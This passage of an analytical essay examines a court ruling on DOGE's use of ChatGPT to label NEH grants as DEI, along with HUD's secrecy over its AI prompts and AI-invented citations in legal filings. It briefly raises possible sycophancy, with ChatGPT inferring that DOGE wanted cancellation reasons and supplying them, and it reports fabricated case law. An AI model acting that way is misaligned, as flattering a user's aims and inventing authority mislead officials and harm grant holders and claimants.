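| Exhibition at a whaling museum | It would create "an inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
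| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| History of how the plastics industry lobbied cities | The industry persuaded officials to favour plastics |

The explanation about plastics has nothing to do with diversity, apart from a "#DEI" tag at the end. At 178 characters, it also exceeded the length limit.

The wording of the question probably explains many of these answers. Almost any humanities project could be said to relate "at all" to an undefined term, and the whaling museum's own description included the word "inclusive". The format also put the answer first, so the explanation was more likely to justify the answer than to test it.

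McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may also have inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That would be sycophancy, but the opinion cites no test of it, and ChatGPT didn't always answer "Yes". It answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans but "No" for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

### From an answer to a cancelled grant

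Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. DOGE labelled 1,057 grants as DEI this way, and all of them were on the cancellation list. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a case in which he had read an explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

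Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, received the list without knowing that ChatGPT had helped produce it. On April 1 he emailed Fox that nothing justified cancelling a project if the stated rationale showed no connection with DEI. He added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

DOGE drafted the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature on them and sent them from outside NEH's email system. One version told grant holders that NEH was "repurposing its funding allocations in a new direction". That version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so the Roman law scholars could not have known there was a bad explanation to contest.

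McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon didn't accept this, because McDonald's own email contradicted it and he couldn't explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. Two senior NEH employees had also told grant holders that DOGE made the cancellations.

For many grants, ChatGPT seems to have supplied a reason for a decision that officials would have made anyway. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 awarded under President Biden, so a "No" from the model rarely saved a grant. McDonald recalled that the aim was to have as much of a "clean slate" as possible. A "Yes" did matter, though, since Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI couldn't go on the list to keep.

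### Whose classifications they were

The government argued that any discrimination in the labels was ChatGPT's doing, and that Fox had used the chatbot only to bring out the context of each grant. McMahon compared this to a comedian's excuse that the devil made her do it, and held that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". The reasoning has three steps:

1. DOGE chose the tool, wrote the question and decided what to look for.
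2. DOGE adopted the answers as its reasons for cancelling grants, without any meaningful review.
3. Classifications that the government adopts in its official actions are its own for constitutional purposes, even if software produced them.

The second step matters most for other agencies. An answer that an official reads and rejects never becomes part of the agency's action. If the official reads it and agrees, the agency is presumably responsible for it too, so careful review can catch errors but doesn't let the agency blame the software for those that remain. Fox also endorsed some of the answers under oath. Asked why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

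The explanation a model writes may not be the real cause of its answer. ChatGPT might have said yes to the Colfax project for some reason unrelated to the explanation it gave. This matters much less to a court than to a researcher studying the model, because the government put that explanation in its own spreadsheet as the reason for acting.

The ruling makes an agency answerable for using a model's output, but it doesn't find that an official weighed what the output said. An agency might still argue that if the output belongs to the government, the model's discussion of costs and alternatives could count as the agency's own consideration of them. The ruling doesn't support that argument. Ascher's argument against rubber-stamping concerns whether an official weighed the output, which McMahon had no need to decide.

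### What the ruling rests on

McMahon ruled for the grant holders on three grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government cancelled grants because it associated them with a viewpoint it disliked or with the Biden administration, which violated the First Amendment.
- **Equal protection.** DOGE used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants, which violated the Fifth Amendment.
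- **Lack of statutory authority.** Congress gave power over NEH's grants to its chairperson and gave DOGE none.

The evidence on equal protection included a keyword search as well as the use of ChatGPT. Fox had searched the descriptions for a list of "Detection Codes" that included "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". The same constitutional objection applied to both methods, though keyword search is a much older technique.

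The plaintiffs argued under the APA for arbitrary-and-capricious review, the test from *State Farm*. McMahon left the APA claims undecided because winning them would have given the plaintiffs nothing more, so the ruling doesn't rest on that test. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 suggest that some APA challenges to cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which mainly hears claims for money.

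The final judgment does not decide whether it is arbitrary to cancel a grant because of a one-sentence answer from a chatbot. Earlier rulings in the case may add to the confusion. In July 2025 McMahon found that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed on an APA claim, but only to the extent that the claim depended on the free speech violation. A December 2025 ruling on the government's records also quoted *State Farm*.

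McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds, but she didn't require immediate payment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the government appealed to the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, and the case was still open in late August. There is no sign of a decision since. According to ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding*, the plaintiffs are separately appealing over closed NEH offices and programmes. That appeal doesn't concern the use of ChatGPT.

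### How far the ruling applies to regulations

Fox's question did not mention the statute. Congress had told NEH to support work that reflects "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities. Under that provision, a connection with diversity could be a reason to fund a project. McMahon found no indication that Fox or Cavanaugh had read it. Even a correct answer from the model would not have shown whether the law required, authorised or forbade a cancellation.

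The NEH case's holding on attribution should apply fairly easily to regulations. If a tool like HUD's wrongly reports that a section "lacks a statutory basis" and the agency prints this in a final rule, the agency can hardly blame Gemini for the mistake. That would probably be true even without the NEH case, since courts already judge an agency by the reasons it publishes.

The ground about authority could also matter, because DOGE wrote the prompts for HUD's tool as well. A challenger would need evidence that HUD controlled the decisions only formally, such as an email from a HUD official conceding that DOGE made the decision.

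The constitutional grounds are less likely to help. An agency that repeals a rule about housing inspections because a model misread the statute has made a legal error, but it hasn't punished anyone's speech. Equal protection might matter more in benefits cases, if a model's draft gave a claimant's nationality as a reason to doubt their evidence. One trial judge made this decision, and other judges are free to reject it.

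### How the prompt became public

The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete because it didn't show how the government had selected the grants, and ordered the government to produce more documents and make officials available for questioning.

About 3,700 more documents followed in January 2026. The government withheld another 96 as privileged, and the Clearinghouse reports that the judge ordered their release. In March the judge also let the plaintiffs repost videos of the testimony by former DOGE staff, according to Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al*.

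Challengers to an ordinary rule would find it harder to get as much evidence as the NEH plaintiffs did. Courts usually confine challengers to the agency's record, and the *Morgan* cases limit the questioning of officials. The NEH plaintiffs could point to an obvious gap in the record, and their free speech claims depended on the officials' motives. An agency that leaves a model's prompts out of a record that otherwise looks complete might never face the same questions.

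Even here the evidence was incomplete, because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of the messages were gone. McMahon criticised the government's failure to preserve records but refused to impose sanctions, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and partly because they hadn't shown that anyone deleted them to hide evidence.

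### HUD's refusal to release its prompts

Lauren Harper, who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that HUD withheld from Democracy Forward more than 100 documents about how DOGE's team used AI to find regulations to change or eliminate. HUD described some of the material as "deliberative AI input". It relied on a Freedom of Information Act exemption that protects an agency's internal deliberations, and for some records it also claimed the presidential communications privilege.

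There is a reasonable case for protecting drafts. Officials need to be able to test bad ideas, and some of the best uses of a model involve this, such as asking it for the strongest argument against the agency's own position. If opponents could obtain that exchange and quote it in court, careful officials would have a reason to stop asking. A released prompt could also mislead the public if the agency rejected the model's entire reply.

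The argument for disclosure is that a prompt can contain the test an agency actually applied. In the NEH case, nobody could have worked out from the cancellation letters why a whaling museum had lost its grant, but the prompt's words "relate at all to DEI" make the reason fairly clear. Harper, who advocates disclosure, warns that if prompts are exempt, agencies could hide the making of nearly any policy that involves an algorithm. Harper's narrower point, that HUD cited no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for exempting prompts, is harder to dismiss. The exemption is discretionary, so HUD could release the documents even if it applies.

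The case for withholding records is strongest for an official's exploratory conversation with a language model and weakest for standing instructions like DOGE's, which resemble a staff manual. HUD has already released the guide its human reviewers used to judge the tool's recommendations, and the instructions to the software seem no more sensitive than that guide.

Whether the prompts count as internal advice depends partly on DOGE's status, which is uncertain. In another case, the government told the Supreme Court that DOGE was "purely advisory", which would help it argue that the prompts are advice. But the NEH ruling found that DOGE had made the decisions itself at at least one agency. If it did the same at HUD, the prompts would look more like the criteria for a decision than like advice.

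A company or tenant harmed by a repeal could instead sue and demand the prompts as part of the record, as the grant holders did. But nobody has publicly traced a HUD rule to the tool, so people affected by such a rule may not know that prompts exist. They might need the withheld documents to find out.

### Invented law in a government brief

A government lawyer's use of AI led to errors in a brief in a lawsuit over drug coverage in the military's health programme. Derence Fivehouse had challenged a change to the covered medicines and wanted to add documents to the administrative record. Rudy Renfer, a lawyer from a federal prosecutor's office representing the Defense Department, filed the brief to oppose this. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina said the brief contained invented quotations, false accounts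 of what earlier cases had decided, and a citation to page 296 of an opinion that ends on page 295.

Fivehouse spotted the errors. Renfer first told the court that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft, and didn't mention AI. At a hearing in March 2026, after the judge began going through the errors, he admitted that he had saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. The court publicly reprimanded him. It would ordinarily have considered a heavier sanction, but took into account the professional consequences he had already suffered.

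The court noted that the brief's underlying legal arguments were valid. A supervisor who knew the law well might therefore have read the brief and found nothing wrong. The only way to catch the errors was to open the cited cases. Fivehouse had every reason to do that, but a claimant who receives a refusal letter and has no lawyer may not know how.

The case concerns a lawyer's duty to the court, which is stricter than any duty that applies to an official drafting a rule. It doesn't show that the Defense Department used a model to decide which medicines to cover. But the court said it is now foreseeable that AI tools will invent legal authority when asked for legal analysis, so an agency that publishes an invented citation would have trouble arguing that nobody could have expected it.

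Invented law does more direct harm in an agency's decision than in a brief, where it can be struck out while the agency's decision stands. In *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre* (2025), the Bombay High Court in India set aside a tax assessment based partly on court decisions that didn't exist and sent it back for a new decision. The judges seem to have suspected AI, since they warned officials who decide cases not to rely blindly on its results.

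### Estimating error rates from court cases

Researchers could use the NEH documents to measure ChatGPT's accuracy better than the opinion does. ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, has published the spreadsheet of DOGE's review, so they could draw a random sample of the descriptions and have several people label them without seeing ChatGPT's answers. The labelers would first have to agree on what "relates to DEI" means, because Fox never defined it. Many of ChatGPT's answers would count as correct under a broad definition, but a large share might be wrong under a narrow one.

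Judge McMahon chose examples to illustrate a legal point and had no need to estimate an error rate. Several are memorable because they are so absurd. The examples prove that the process could produce nonsense and that nobody removed it, but they don't show how often this happened. Even an exact rate would apply only to one vague question about short descriptions. A model given the full text of a statute and a precise question might do much better or fail in other ways.

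The cases that reach court are also a poor guide to how often agencies' models make mistakes. The NEH cancelled all the grants within a few days, and many of the people who lost them belonged to national organisations that could pay for a lawsuit. Someone who loses a few weeks of unemployment benefit is much less able to sue, especially if the decision letter doesn't mention a model. Mistakes in people's favour rarely lead to lawsuits, because a claimant who wrongly receives benefits has no reason to sue.
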